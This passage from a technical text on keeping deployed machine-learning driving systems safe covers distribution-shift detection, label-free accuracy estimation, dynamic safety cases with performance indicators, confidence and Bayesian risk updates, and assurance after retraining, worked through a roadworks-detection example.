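where η is the size and direction of the bet, chosen before the input arrives. Without a shift, the factor averages 1, so the gambler cannot expect to gain. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. With α = 5%, the alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 20. If η is 1 and every new score has a rank of 0.9, the wealth grows by a factor of 1.4 each time and passes 20 after nine inputs.

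Because the reference data are a limited sample, the ranks may be slightly off even without a shift. The method Liu and colleagues build on charges the gambler a small tax on each bet to compensate. With 1,000 reference scores and a 95% confidence band, the tax cancels any gain from a shift that moves the average rank by less than about 4 percentage points. The 5% limit on false alarms holds only if the band is correct, and allowing for the chance that it is not raises the overall limit to just under 10%. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) presents an alternative that keeps the overall probability of a false alarm within the chosen limit.

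A gambler who keeps betting during a long quiet period loses money and has to win it back before the alarm can go off, which delays detection when a shift comes late. Liu and colleagues therefore divide the starting money among many gamblers, one of whom starts betting at each new input, so the one who starts just after the shift has no losses to win back. They tested this on photographs with severe artificial damage, such as blur or noise. After 8,000 clean photographs, their monitor typically needed 51 damaged ones to raise the alarm, while the previous method needed 245.

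The guarantee depends on details that are easy to get wrong. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) runs 50 such bets in parallel against one fixed reference set. The paper states that its false alarm limit is unproven for this arrangement and has only been checked in tests.

The assumption that inputs are independent is a bigger problem for a car. A hundred pictures from one rainy street are nearly identical, and a betting-based test could raise a false alarm on them even if rain was well represented in the reference data. An operator could reduce the problem by using one randomly chosen picture per trip. Fifty-one pictures would then require 51 trips, which a large fleet completes in minutes but a single car may take days to make.

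### Estimating accuracy without labels

These tests detect that something has changed, but the operator needs to know whether the system still meets its requirement. Several methods try to estimate a model's accuracy on new data before anyone has labelled it.

One simple method, from Garg and colleagues, uses a model's confidence scores to estimate its accuracy on unlabelled cases. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled test cases above it equals the model's accuracy on those cases. Suppose a model judges 950 of 1,000 test scenes correctly, and 950 scenes have a confidence above 0.7. The threshold is then 0.7, and if only 900 of the next 1,000 unlabelled scenes exceed it, the method estimates that accuracy has fallen from 95% to 90%. Garg and colleagues also proved that no such method works for every shift.

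This works if the relationship between low confidence and errors stays about the same. The roadworks panels could change that relationship. If 300 of the new scenes contain panels and the model judges 90 of them wrongly with high confidence, the estimate does not fall. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticises methods that use only the model's own outputs because a shift can amplify the model's biases. The paper instead combines those outputs with the answers of a large general-purpose model and measures how often the original model agrees with the combination. The result depends on the larger model being right where the original is wrong, which is plausible for roadworks panels but needs to be tested.

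*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) describes another approach, which estimates a radar detector's error rate using optimal transport. Optimal transport measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The method uses the mix of labels in the training data as its reference, because the detector's own answers may already be distorted. Most of its estimates were within 0.1 of the true error rate, and they were less sensitive to shifts than the simplest estimate, which is based on the detector's average confidence.

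That is useful for noticing a collapse in performance, but an error of 0.1 is 10 percentage points. The manufacturer's detector in the roadworks example is allowed to miss only 0.5% of closures, so an estimate this rough cannot establish whether it meets the requirement. The estimate might also become less accurate if the real mix of objects changes, because it uses the training labels as a reference.

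According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), methods commonly assume that the inputs have changed but the right answer for each input has not. The paper also considers data quality problems that coincide with a change in the population. A car may move to a new district in the same week that its camera lens gets dirty, and an estimate that allows for only one of these changes can be wrong.

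### Harmless alarms and harmful silence

A detected shift is harmless if the model handles the new inputs as well as the old ones. Tests on large samples often raise alarms about harmless shifts. With a million roadside objects, a change in the share of orange objects from 60% to 60.2% would be highly significant in a two-sample test. In the earlier model of orange objects, that change would raise the error rate by at most 0.025 percentage points if only the mix of colours had changed. An alarm is therefore a reason to label some of the new data before restricting or retraining the system, unless the possible harm is too serious to allow the delay.

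In the reverse case, which is more dangerous, no test of the inputs can detect a harmful concept shift. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) constructs an extreme example, in which some of the right answers change at random while the distribution of the inputs stays the same.

If some orange markers began to warn only of work on the verge, the other monitors would not react either, because all measured conditions would remain within the ODD, each marker would look familiar, and estimates based on the model's confidence would not change.

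A second model that checks the first would also fail to detect the change. *Practical security of evidence for regulated artificial intelligence modules* (Esche, Ho and colleagues) proposes such a monitor for measuring instruments. The monitor learns to imitate an AI module and issues a warning when its agreement with the module over recent inputs falls by more than 3%. This can reveal an unannounced software change, but if the module keeps giving the same answers after they have become wrong, their outputs still match and the monitor issues no warning. The monitor also keeps learning from the module while agreement is high, so it may follow a slow change in the module without issuing a warning.

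Detecting a concept shift requires information about the right answers. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) shows that conformal test martingales can detect one if they compare inputs with the same label. Counting errors can also be enough. In the earlier example, the changed meaning of orange markers raised the error rate from 20% to 35%, which even millions of unlabelled pictures would not reveal. If reviewers label 100 randomly chosen objects, they can expect about 20 errors before the change and 35 after it. An alarm set at 28 or more errors would give a false alarm about 3% of the time and catch the change about 94% of the time.

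## Checking whether the safety claims still hold

An operator can learn from an alarm about unfamiliar pictures or a rising error rate that something has changed, but not whether the system may keep running. That depends on which safety claims relied on the old conditions and whether other evidence still supports them. Engineers can determine this quickly only if they have already linked fleet measurements to individual claims and decided which values would be evidence against each claim.

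### Dynamic safety cases

Diemert recounts in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2026) that for a long time, engineers prepared a safety case at the end of a project, used it to decide on release and often did not maintain it afterwards. Such a document can stop matching what people do in practice. Habli illustrates this in the slides *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance* with pages from a Boeing 757 handbook before and after pilots had written their own notes on them. The slides also quote a warning from the inquiry into the crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft about a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety.

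Denney, Pai and Habli proposed an alternative in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015). Besides the usual argument and evidence, a dynamic safety case contains monitors for the assumptions engineers are least sure of, a measure of confidence in the claims, and rules for what to do when a monitored value changes. Habli gives two examples of such rules. If traffic density reaches a limit that the argument assumes it will stay below, one rule deletes the parts of the argument that depend on that assumption. If confidence in a claim falls below a threshold, the other rule creates an urgent task for an engineer to inspect the evidence behind the claim.

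In the roadworks example, the monitored value could be the share of lane closures that crews mark with something other than cones. Once this share passes a limit, the cone tests no longer count under the rule as support for the claim that the car recognises closed lanes in time. The claim then lacks sufficient evidence, so the function is inadmissible under the definition used here, even if the car does still recognise closed lanes in time.

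### Indicators tied to claims

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, requires manufacturers to include measurements called safety performance indicators (SPIs) in the safety case. Each SPI has a threshold and is linked to one safety claim, and a value beyond the threshold counts against that claim. For the claim about closed lanes, an SPI could be the share of announced closures that the cars fail to recognise, with a threshold of 0.5%.

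Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) describe the standard's requirements in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. A manufacturer must use leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, in addition to lagging ones, such as crashes. It must also record which version of a component each measurement belongs to and reconsider its SPIs whenever it updates the software. The standard strongly recommends comparing the predictions of leading indicators with later crash figures and recalibrating the indicators.

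A system can still be safe when one of its safety claims is violated. A safety case is structured as a tree, with a claim about the whole system at the top and claims about its parts below. If a detector misses its target, a laser scanner may still stop the car in time, so violations of claims about components are more common and less serious than violations near the top. They are useful because they can give engineers time to act before anyone is hurt.

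UL 4600 treats a violated SPI as a violated claim, but Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim can also be false while its SPI stays within the threshold.

### Asking what could make each claim false

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, use the safety case to decide what to monitor. They ask what could happen in operation to defeat each claim, assumption and piece of evidence. For each answer, they define what to monitor, how to judge the result, and which value should trigger a response. If engineers instead attached SPIs to whatever data they had, nobody would know whether they had left out an important claim. The table shows some of the paper's examples for an automated car's object detector.

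| What the safety case relies on | What could defeat it | What to monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector meets its safety requirement | It performs worse in use than in tests | Missed pedestrians across the fleet | Misses per 1,000 miles exceed the test rate by 10% |
| The test cases cover the operating conditions | Real conditions differ from the predicted ones | Light levels, surfaces and colours in camera images | Images fall outside the range of the tests |
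| The test vehicle resembles the vehicles in use | Someone changes a sensor or processor | Vehicle change reports | Notice of a modification |
| The developers followed a sound process for this detector | The car runs different software | Software version | An unapproved version is running |
| The camera gives accurate images | Its calibration is out of date | Maintenance records | More than six months since calibration |

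Several of these monitors need no sensor, because a maintenance record or a supplier's notice can undermine a claim as effectively as a camera image. In the roadworks example, an engineer who asked what could defeat the claim about closed lanes would find the assumption about cones. The obvious monitor for that assumption is the road authority's list of approved markers, which would take very little effort to read once a month.

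The 10% margin in the table's first row is deliberately strict because Hawkins and Ryan Conmy want an early sign that the test results no longer describe the detector. In the example, the detector did comfortably better in tests than required, so the trigger can go off while the requirement still holds. But a trigger like this is reliable only over a long enough distance. If the tests showed ten misses per 1,000 miles, chance alone would push the count above eleven in about 30% of 1,000-mile periods. Over 100,000 miles, chance would almost never produce a 10% excess. The count of misses also has to come from reviewed recordings.

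The method goes through the claims systematically but relies on people to think of the challenges. Diemert interviewed 19 practitioners, 12 of whom had used such challenges, and one recalled finding "something like 25 problems that we had not seen previously". Some said they did not know when to stop looking.

Experts do not agree well on what makes a good challenge either. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025) analysed how two safety experts had rated challenges that a language model wrote for two industrial safety cases. For a car's adaptive cruise control, the experts gave the same rating to the reasons behind 42 of the 75 challenges, or 56%, slightly less than the 57% expected by chance. Most of their ratings were high, so their disagreements were often about whether a reason was specific or generic. Even so, two teams that apply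 the method to the same safety case will probably end up with different monitors.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

An SPI with a simple threshold gives a yes-or-no answer. Herd and Heinemann replace this with a running measure of confidence, using a framework called subjective logic. It describes an opinion about a claim with three numbers that add up to 1: belief that the claim is true, disbelief, and uncertainty due to a lack of evidence. With r observations for the claim, s against it and a fixed weight W, the total is n = r + s + W. Each of the three numbers is a share of that total:

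b = r / n

d = s / n

u = W / n

The weight W is usually 2, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. With no observations, b and d are zero and u is 1. The uncertainty shrinks as observations accumulate, whether they support or contradict the claim.

In its test before deployment, Herd and Heinemann's cone detector made 2,334 detections and 106 misses. Adding W = 2 gives a total of 2,442, and dividing each number by that total gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. Herd and Heinemann then raise the uncertainty by hand, because a large test can still use a poor dataset.

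While the car drives, a monitor checks ten camera frames at a time. It counts a frame as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Ten frames without a violation give a belief of 10/12 = 0.83, no disbelief and an uncertainty of 2/12 = 0.17. The uncertainty is much higher than after the test because ten frames provide little evidence.

The system then combines the new opinion with the old one in two steps. First, cumulative fusion adds the new evidence to the old. A window without violations raises the number of successes from 2,334 to 2,344, so belief rises by about 0.0002. If the window contained violations, a penalty then moves part of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the window's own disbelief, and leaves the uncertainty unchanged. With one violation in ten frames, the window's disbelief is 1/12. If the penalty moves exactly that share,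 belief in the claim falls from 0.956 to 0.876 within about a second of driving.

The following table shows the same calculation for other windows, starting from the test counts without the extra uncertainty.

| Frames with a violation | Belief if evidence is only added | Belief after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.956 | 0.956 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.956 | 0.876 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.955 | 0.716 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.952 | 0.159 |

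If new evidence were only added to the old, ten frames in a row in which the detector missed most of the cones would have little effect, because the 2,440 cones from the test would outweigh them. Herd and Heinemann therefore chose the penalty. They argue that a violation is a safety signal that needs a prompt reaction, while a period without violations is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

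After the single violation, belief needs about 443 clean windows to return to its old value, but at ten frames per second that takes less than seven and a half minutes of driving. The published rule also counts a frame without any cones as a success, so a few minutes on an empty road would restore confidence in a cone detector that had not been tested on any cones. An operator who adopts the method should leave such frames out.

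### The simulation and its limits

Herd and Heinemann tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator. In one scene the detector missed several cones, probably because other cones hid them. Belief in the claim fell at once and recovered gradually. Over a longer drive with repeated violations, the initial uncertainty turned mostly into disbelief, while in a segment without violations it turned into belief. Much of the uncertainty remained after a short night drive, which produced too little evidence.

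The scenarios show that the formula works as intended, but not that a drop in belief predicts danger on a real road. The simulator supplies the position of every cone, so the monitor can count the cones that the detector missed. A real car would need another way to find missed cones, such as comparing the detector's output with the laser scanner's or reviewing the recording later, and that method would also make errors.

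The method also treats successive windows as independent. If a car recording ten frames per second takes a minute to pass one row of cones, it collects 600 frames, and the formula gives an uncertainty of 2/602, or 0.3%. But all 600 frames show the same cones in the same light. If they amount to a single observation, the uncertainty should be 2/3. Herd and Heinemann acknowledge the assumption and want to model the connection between windows in later work.

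Another difficulty is that the belief of 0.956, calculated from the test counts, describes how often the detector finds a cone and does not depend on the recall the specification requires. A result of 95.66% on 2,440 cones makes it almost certain that the detector meets a 93% requirement on that kind of data, and almost certain that it fails a 97% requirement. An engineer still has to compare the belief with the requirement before drawing a conclusion about the claim.

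### A Bayesian alternative

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, object that invalidating part of an argument does not show how much the risk has changed. They use ordinary probability to calculate that change. Their example is an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. If the runway markings are hard to see, a fallback should switch the network off before the aircraft leaves the centreline.

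In their invented example, the fallback worked in 24 of 32 tests before deployment. They represent what engineers know about its success rate as a Beta distribution, a curve over all possible rates from 0 to 1. Beta(24, 8) has an average of 24/32 = 75%. In operation, the fallback then fails in 4 of 10 taxi runs. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability with new data, here only requires adding the 6 successes and 4 failures to the earlier counts. This gives Beta(30, 12), with an average of 30/42 = 71.4%.

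The four failures also raise the estimated frequency of obscured markings from 5% to 6.7%. Denney and Pai put both new figures into a model of how the aircraft could run off the side of the runway. The estimated probability rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000 taxi runs, a risk ratio (the new figure divided by the approved one) of 1.49. The risk stays in the same official category, "low", so an operator who looked only at categories would miss the increase.

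The example also illustrates practical drift, in which staff relax a safety measure a little to get aircraft off the runway faster, nothing bad happens, and they relax another. In a second calculation, the emergency brakes also come on later, and the probability rises to 24 in 100,000, fifteen times the approved figure. That exceeds the accepted limit even if no aircraft has yet run off the runway.

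Ten runs is a small sample, however. The SPI in the example allows two failures in ten. A fallback that still worked exactly 75% of the time would exceed that limit in 47% of sets of ten runs, and would fail four or more times in 22% of them. Because the sample is so small, the Bayesian estimate moves by less than four percentage points.

The calculation also counts all ten runs as tests of the fallback but assumes the markings were obscured only in the four where it failed. If the aircraft needed the fallback only in those four runs, it failed every time it was needed, and the risk ratio would be roughly 1.7. An operator therefore has to record how often a safety measure was needed as well as how often it failed.

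Both methods depend on independent observations, and Denney and Pai advise rechecking that independence as data accumulate. Their prototype passes only average values through the risk model, so its output does not show the uncertainty in the result. But the output has a clear meaning, which makes it better suited to deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The penalty in subjective logic has no such meaning, though it reacts much sooner. An operator could use the penalty to decide when to call in an engineer, who could then use the Bayesian estimate to help judge the risk. Herd and Heinemann also regard the two approaches as complementary.

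Of the 19 practitioners Diemert interviewed, 13 had a negative opinion of numerical confidence in safety cases, and at most two had used it for a real system. Diemert found the participants through professional contacts, so these figures may not represent the whole field. One participant said that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number." Participants worried that outsiders would mistake a score for a probability of failure, and that nobody could say whether a rise from 0.82 to 0.87 was enough to deploy a system. These objections apply less to a Bayesian estimate based on counted events than to a score that experts choose by judgement. Diemert proposes a language in which engineers express belief in phrases such as "very high" and can make that belief depend on whether an SPI holds.

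### Old evidence after the world has changed

Uncertainty in these formulas falls as evidence accumulates and never rises by itself. The 2,440 cones from the test therefore keep it close to zero even after road crews switch from cones to panels, although nobody has tested the detector on panels.

Old test results can also hide a failure in new data. Earlier, the detector's overall recall fell to about 88%, below the required 93%, when panels made up 30% of the markers. Suppose reviewers label 500 recent markers and the detector found 440 of them, or 88%. An engineer who adds these to the old test results gets 2,774 out of 2,940, or 94.4%, and wrongly concludes that the detector still meets the requirement.

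Herd and Heinemann suggest discounting evidence by age, so that uncertainty grows when no new evidence arrives, but they leave the details to later work. If observations lose half their weight every year, the test counts only an eighth as much after three years. This makes the combined recall 90.9%, and the problem becomes visible. But if the panels appear one month after approval, the test still has nearly all its weight and the combined recall is still 94.3%.

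Age is a poor guide to whether evidence still applies. A test on cones remains good evidence after five years wherever crews use the same cones, but may be worthless for panels after a week. A better approach is to record the assumption behind each piece of evidence and remove the evidence when that assumption fails, as the update rules of a dynamic safety case do. This works only for changes that someone has noticed. Discounting older evidence is a useful precaution against unnoticed changes. Looking at the newest data separately is even simpler, since 440 out of 500 is 88%, which is plainly below 93%.

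### When an indicator is within its limit but the claim is false

The cone monitor counts a violation only when the detector misses at least half of the cones in a frame. A detector that missed four out of ten cones in every frame would never trigger a violation. Its recall would be 60%, far below anything the test suggested, yet belief in its performance would rise with each window. A stricter threshold would catch this case but would raise more alarms over cones that other objects briefly hide.

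Ratiu and colleagues add that a safety case is too large for every claim to have its own SPI, so some failures will go undetected. They propose eight further indicators, called meta-SPIs, to test whether the SPIs are effective. The clearest sign that they are not is a serious accident, or the violation of a claim high in the tree, without any earlier violation lower down. This means that the leading indicators failed to detect a problem, and engineers need to add new ones.

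Other meta-SPIs measure how well engineers handle violations. If new violations of an SPI arrive before engineers finish analysing earlier ones, the team is overloaded and the operator should restrict the system immediately. If engineers cannot find the cause of a violation, the system needs better diagnostics. If the same violation recurs after a correction or a restriction, the response was not enough.

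Waymo's recall history shows some of these signs. Its cars entered closed freeway lanes again after the first mitigations in spring 2026 and after the remedy in June. If any recurrence after a correction had counted as a failed check, Waymo would have had to tighten limits at the first new incident in October. That rule might have been too strict, since one recurrence among many correctly handled closures can still be within the accepted rate.

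Even with meta-SPIs, a missing indicator comes to light only when a higher claim fails, which may be after an accident. Ratiu and colleagues call their set incomplete and have yet to validate it. Reviewing a random sample of real cases is still the most direct protection against a claim that is false even though its indicator is satisfied, because it does not depend on anyone having chosen the right threshold.

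### What a failed check triggers

A failed check has to start both a quick reaction in the car or the fleet and a slower search for the cause. *Towards Continuous Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems* (Schleiss, Carella and Kurzidem, 2022) describes monitors that trigger an immediate safety reaction and also begin a redesign and update. In *A vision for the dynamic safety assurance of ML-enabled autonomous driving systems*, Belle, Hemmati and Lethbridge propose that a car might pull over when confidence falls below a set level. They would also let the car direct its sensors to look for more evidence. Their system is a plan, however, and they note that the standard notations for safety cases do not yet sufficiently support live updates.

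For the fleet, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy begin with an impact assessment. Engineers look up every part of the safety case that refers to the trigger and ask whether the problem affects all vehicles or only those in one region. If they find a rebuttal, such as evidence that another sensor reliably detects the same pedestrians, they should record it in the safety case. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy also allow the rebuttal that a violation arose from unusual conditions that are unlikely to return. That argument needs particular care with learned systems, because the first failure on a new kind of object also looks like an isolated case.

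The time available for this analysis depends on the size of the fleet. In the roadworks example, the cars entered 6.9 closed lanes per million kilometres after the panels appeared, above the limit of one. At 200 kilometres per car per day, a fleet of 100 cars would enter about one closed lane during a week of analysis, and a fleet of 2,000 would enter about 19. The operator of the larger fleet should therefore restrict its cars first and investigate afterwards.

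If no rebuttal holds, the mildest restriction is a lower speed, which helps when the detector recognises panels late. Suppose it finds them at 40 metres instead of 150. With half a second to react and moderately firm braking of 5 metres per second squared, a car needs about 148 metres to stop from 130 km/h but only 36 metres from 60 km/h. If the detector misses the panels, a lower speed does not keep the car out of the lane, but it would make a collision less severe.

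In that case the operator can narrow the operational design domain (ODD), for example with a geofence, a boundary on the map that the cars may not cross. A geofence around announced closures would leave most of the motorway open, but it would not cover emergency closures. If those are too frequent, the operator has to exclude all motorways where crews use panels.

Another option is more supervision, and Herd and Heinemann list increased human oversight among the measures that a drop in confidence could trigger. A remote operator could watch each car as it approaches an announced closure and confirm that it leaves the lane. The car's location has to trigger this supervision, because the car's own uncertainty may stay low. The operator also needs enough time to react, so supervision works better if the car is driving slower than 130 km/h.

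Suspending the whole service is the last resort, for violations that threaten a claim near the top of the safety case or continue despite tighter restrictions. Ratiu et al. and Hawkins and Ryan Conmy both include suspension as an extreme measure.

Operators also need to avoid switching restrictions on and off with every fluctuation in confidence. Herd and Heinemann recommend acting only when a drop persists for a set time or number of observations, and recording each decision for later audit. Waiting loses some of the speed that their penalty was meant to provide. For a claim whose failure could kill a road worker, it makes more sense to impose the restriction at the first credible violation and require persistent good results before lifting it.

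While a restriction is in force, the safety case has to state it at the top level, as Hawkins and Ryan Conmy advise, and monitoring continues. The cause of the failure may also lie in how the company works. *Continuous Learning Approach to Safety Engineering* (2022), by Johansson and Koopman, argues that field results should also show which engineering practices improve safety, which ones manufacturers could drop, and which ones they need to add. If the panels surprised the manufacturer because nobody was reading the road authority's notices, retraining the detector will not keep the manufacturer from missing later notices.

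## Retraining a system and renewing its evidence

A restriction keeps cars away from closures they cannot recognise but does not improve their detector. To lift the restriction in the roadworks example, the manufacturer must train a new version of it that recognises panels as well as cones. The new version has different weights, so the old test results are for software that will no longer run in the cars. The manufacturer has to decide where to do the training, what to test again, and how much of the old evidence still applies.

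### Offline cycles, learning in the field and experiments

The SafeTRANS roadmap names three ways for a long-lived system to adapt to slowly changing conditions. In cyclic learning, systems collect data while in use, developers train a new version offline, and the systems in the field then receive it. In passive self-learning, a system retrains itself in the field on the data it happens to collect. In active self-learning, it also experiments to detect and understand changes around it.

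A car that learns passively might use its laser scanner to correct its camera. If the camera misses a panel and the scanner picks it up a second later, the car could label the earlier pictures itself and adjust the camera's detector overnight. A car that learns actively might pass the same panels at different speeds to find out when its detector fails. Slowing down for a second look is harmless, but most experiments that reveal a failure have to risk causing one. On a public road, that risk falls on people who never agreed to it, so such experiments belong on a test track or in a simulator.

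According to the roadmap, engineers understand even less about how to guarantee the safety of such adaptive systems than of systems trained once in advance. This includes systems retrained in offline cycles, so retraining offline does not settle the safety question. It does make evidence easier to collect, because every car runs the same version. Suppose a manufacturer needs 30 million failure-free kilometres to support a claim. A fleet of 2,000 cars, each driving 200 kilometres a day, covers that distance in 75 days. If every car has taught itself something different, each one needs its own evidence, and a single car would take about 411 years to cover the distance.

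Engineers can also repeat a test on a fixed version and reproduce a failure after an accident. If a car changes its weights every night, the version that caused the accident is lost unless the car saved a copy. Another risk is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities while learning new ones. Ullrich and colleagues credit offline updates with reducing this risk, because developers test the new version before releasing it. The usual remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones, which is easier in a data centre than in a car that has discarded most of its recordings.

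Fairness is another reason to train offline. A self-learning car whose owner rarely drives through roadworks would learn little about them, so it would pose a higher risk to road workers than a car that drives through them often. Giving every car the same version removes this difference between owners. However, if most of the training data come from a few large cities, the detector may still work less well elsewhere.

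The main argument for online learning is speed. If an offline cycle takes six weeks and the 2,000 cars keep entering 6.9 closed lanes per million kilometres, they will enter about 116 before the new version arrives. If someone has noticed the problem, the operator can prevent this by restricting the cars in the meantime, so the delay reduces service rather than safety. Online learning could shorten the restriction, but only if the cars get correct labels. If a car misclassifies a closed lane as open and nobody corrects it, the car may train on that error as if it were a correct label.

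Offline training makes it harder to fit a system to local conditions. Developers can train a separate version for each region, but each version then needs its own evidence. With five regional versions and 400 cars running each, driving the 30 million kilometres for every version takes 375 days instead of 75. A possible compromise is to let cars adjust a few parameters, such as the correction for a slightly misaligned camera, within a range that engineers have tested in advance.

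Offline retraining is at present the better choice for a detector that people's lives depend on. The methods for building a safety case also suit it better. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) focuses on models trained offline on labelled examples, and the York method for updated models, discussed below, covers only offline retraining.

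### Finding the evidence that a change affects

Before retraining a system, engineers need to know which parts of its safety case the change affects. Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, propose storing the safety case in a searchable database. They tag each piece of evidence and each assumption and, where possible, express it as a measurable quantity or a logical formula. Engineers can then search for a tag to find the evidence that a change may invalidate, and use the formula to check whether that evidence still holds.

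Cheng and colleagues give the example of a driverless factory vehicle that uses a camera to brake in an emergency. The safety case treats false alarms as a nuisance, not a danger. They make this precise by stating that if the vehicle behind keeps at least its own maximum braking distance, and the vehicle in front stops for an object that does not exist, the gap between them stays above zero until the vehicle in front has stopped.

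Suppose a factory raises the speed limit for the following vehicles from 2 to 3 metres per second. If they brake at 2 metres per second squared, their braking distance grows from 1 metre to 2.25 metres. A search for either tag finds the assumption. A driver who follows at 1.5 metres no longer satisfies it, so the claim that false alarms are harmless is no longer supported, even though the camera software hasn't changed.

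Cheng and colleagues distinguish changes by how much work they cause. If all the evidence remains valid, engineers only update the stored values. For example, this is enough when the camera frame rate increases, because a higher rate can only shorten the vehicle's stopping distance. If some evidence fails, engineers try to restore it, for instance by collecting more data. If the structure of the argument no longer fits, people have to rewrite it. That happens when developers replace a detector that draws boxes around objects with a model that classifies every pixel, because the new model makes different kinds of errors.

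Cheng and colleagues built a working prototype, but their short paper does not measure how many affected claims a search misses. In the roadworks example, a search for "cone" would find the test results on cones but miss a claim tagged "closed lane" whose author had assumed cones without mentioning them. The team suggests repeating some tests even when the search finds nothing wrong, since the argument may have gaps.

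A violated safety performance indicator may call for a change to the safety argument rather than the model. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, describe a life cycle in which engineers start from a general template for the safety argument, adapt it to a particular vehicle during development, and maintain it once the vehicle is in use. After a violation, engineers look for the cause. They may then recalibrate an assumption or threshold, change the structure of the argument, or correct the template so that later projects don't have the same gap.

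One example is automated trucks that are not allowed to drive in heavy snowfall. If the trucks fail to detect snowfall more often than expected, the threshold may have been based on a poor assumption. The trucks may also be driving in weather they cannot handle, in which case the company has to narrow the operational design domain (ODD) or change the sensors.

The life cycle gives no rule for telling these cases apart, and a company under pressure will find it easier to change a threshold than to change the truck. One safeguard is to rederive the threshold from the requirement without looking at the violation. In the roadworks example, the limit of 0.5% missed closures came from 200 closures and one permitted entry per million kilometres. If counts show only 100 closures, raising the limit to 1% is a legitimate recalibration. If the count is still 200, the limit stays at 0.5% and the detector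 has to improve.

### What survives retraining

Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, point out that even a small change in the training data can affect a learned model unpredictably, so current practice would require a complete new safety assessment after every retraining. They want the assessment effort to match the size of the change instead. Their approach is inspired by transfer learning, in which developers freeze most layers of a network and retrain the rest.

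Their process begins with AMLAS, a six-stage method from the University of York for building a safety case for a learned component. When a monitor or a developer signals a change, people assess its impact and record their reasoning. They choose the retraining method and the assurance work together, so that a narrower change to the model also saves work on the safety case. They then repeat only the affected parts of AMLAS. Applied to the panels, the division could look like this:

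| AMLAS stage | What the manufacturer can keep | What it has to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The detector's role in the car and the known hazards | Nothing, if panels create no new hazard |
| Requirements | The permitted share of missed closures | Detailed requirements that mention only cones |
| Data | Checks on the existing cone pictures and their labels | Checks on the panel pictures and on the mix of both |
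| Training | The reasons for choosing this type of network | Records of the new training run |
| Verification | The test cases with cones | All results on those cases, and new tests with panels |
| Deployment | Evidence about the camera and processor | Tests of the new version in the car |

Nearly everything the manufacturer can keep after retraining concerns the task, the data or the hardware. It needs new evidence about the detector's behaviour, even if developers froze most of the network. The frozen layers extract the same features as before, but the retrained layers may turn them into different answers. The manufacturer still saves a lot of time, because computers can repeat the tests overnight, whereas people spent months writing the requirements and labelling the pictures.

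Monitors may also need to be updated. A monitor that compares values inside the model with their normal ranges needs new ranges, since the retrained layers produce different values.

Picardi and colleagues have not yet tried their concept on a real update. They acknowledge that they have no method for partly assuring a model that learns incrementally. No guidance exists on when to collect new data, when to divide existing labels more finely and when to restrict the system instead. In the roadworks example, labels that distinguish cones from panels would take little effort and would let the manufacturer test each kind separately.

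### When a better average hides new errors

Suppose the manufacturer tests both versions on the same 10,000 cases, and accuracy rises from 95% to 96%. The number of errors has fallen from 500 to 400. A comparison case by case shows that the new version corrects 250 of the old errors and makes 150 errors that the old version did not make. Researchers call these new errors negative flips. Their share of all cases is the negative flip rate, which *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines as

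NFR = number of cases that only the old version gets right / number of all cases

Here the rate is 150/10,000, or 1.5%. The two averages alone don't determine it, because they would be the same if the new version had corrected 100 old errors and made no new ones. If the errors were independent, the two versions would share only about 20, and the new version would make about 380 new ones.

The overall improvement in this example is too large to be luck. If the versions were equally good, about 200 of the 400 changed cases would be corrections, give or take 10, but there are 250. Even so, the new errors may be concentrated in one kind of case. Suppose 300 of the cases show cones at night, and the old version gets 285 of them right. If 60 of the new errors are among these cases and none of the corrections are, accuracy on cones at night drops from 95% to 75% while overall accuracy still rises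 to 96%.

A retrained detector's new errors can also make a car less safe if its other parts were designed to compensate for the old errors. Engineers may have programmed the car to slow down in rain because the old detector performed poorly in rain. If the new version is better in rain but worse in low sun, the car slows down in the wrong conditions. Safety drivers face a similar problem because they have learned when to watch the old version closely.

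*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) examines what happens when the original pretrained model is trained again on the old and new data together. Overall accuracy improves, but the negative flip rate is high, meaning that the new model gets many cases wrong that the old one got right. The paper proposes interpolating between the weights of the old and new models, so that the released model stays closer to the old one. The interpolated model is also a new version and needs its own tests.

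Updates like the roadworks one are especially likely to cause such errors. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that negative flips are most likely when developers add new categories to a classifier, as the manufacturer would if it added panels as a separate type. A new category can reduce the right answer's lead over its closest rival, and a small shift in the model is then enough to reverse their order. Some flips affect cases that the old version classified correctly with high confidence, so checking only the doubtful cases would miss them.

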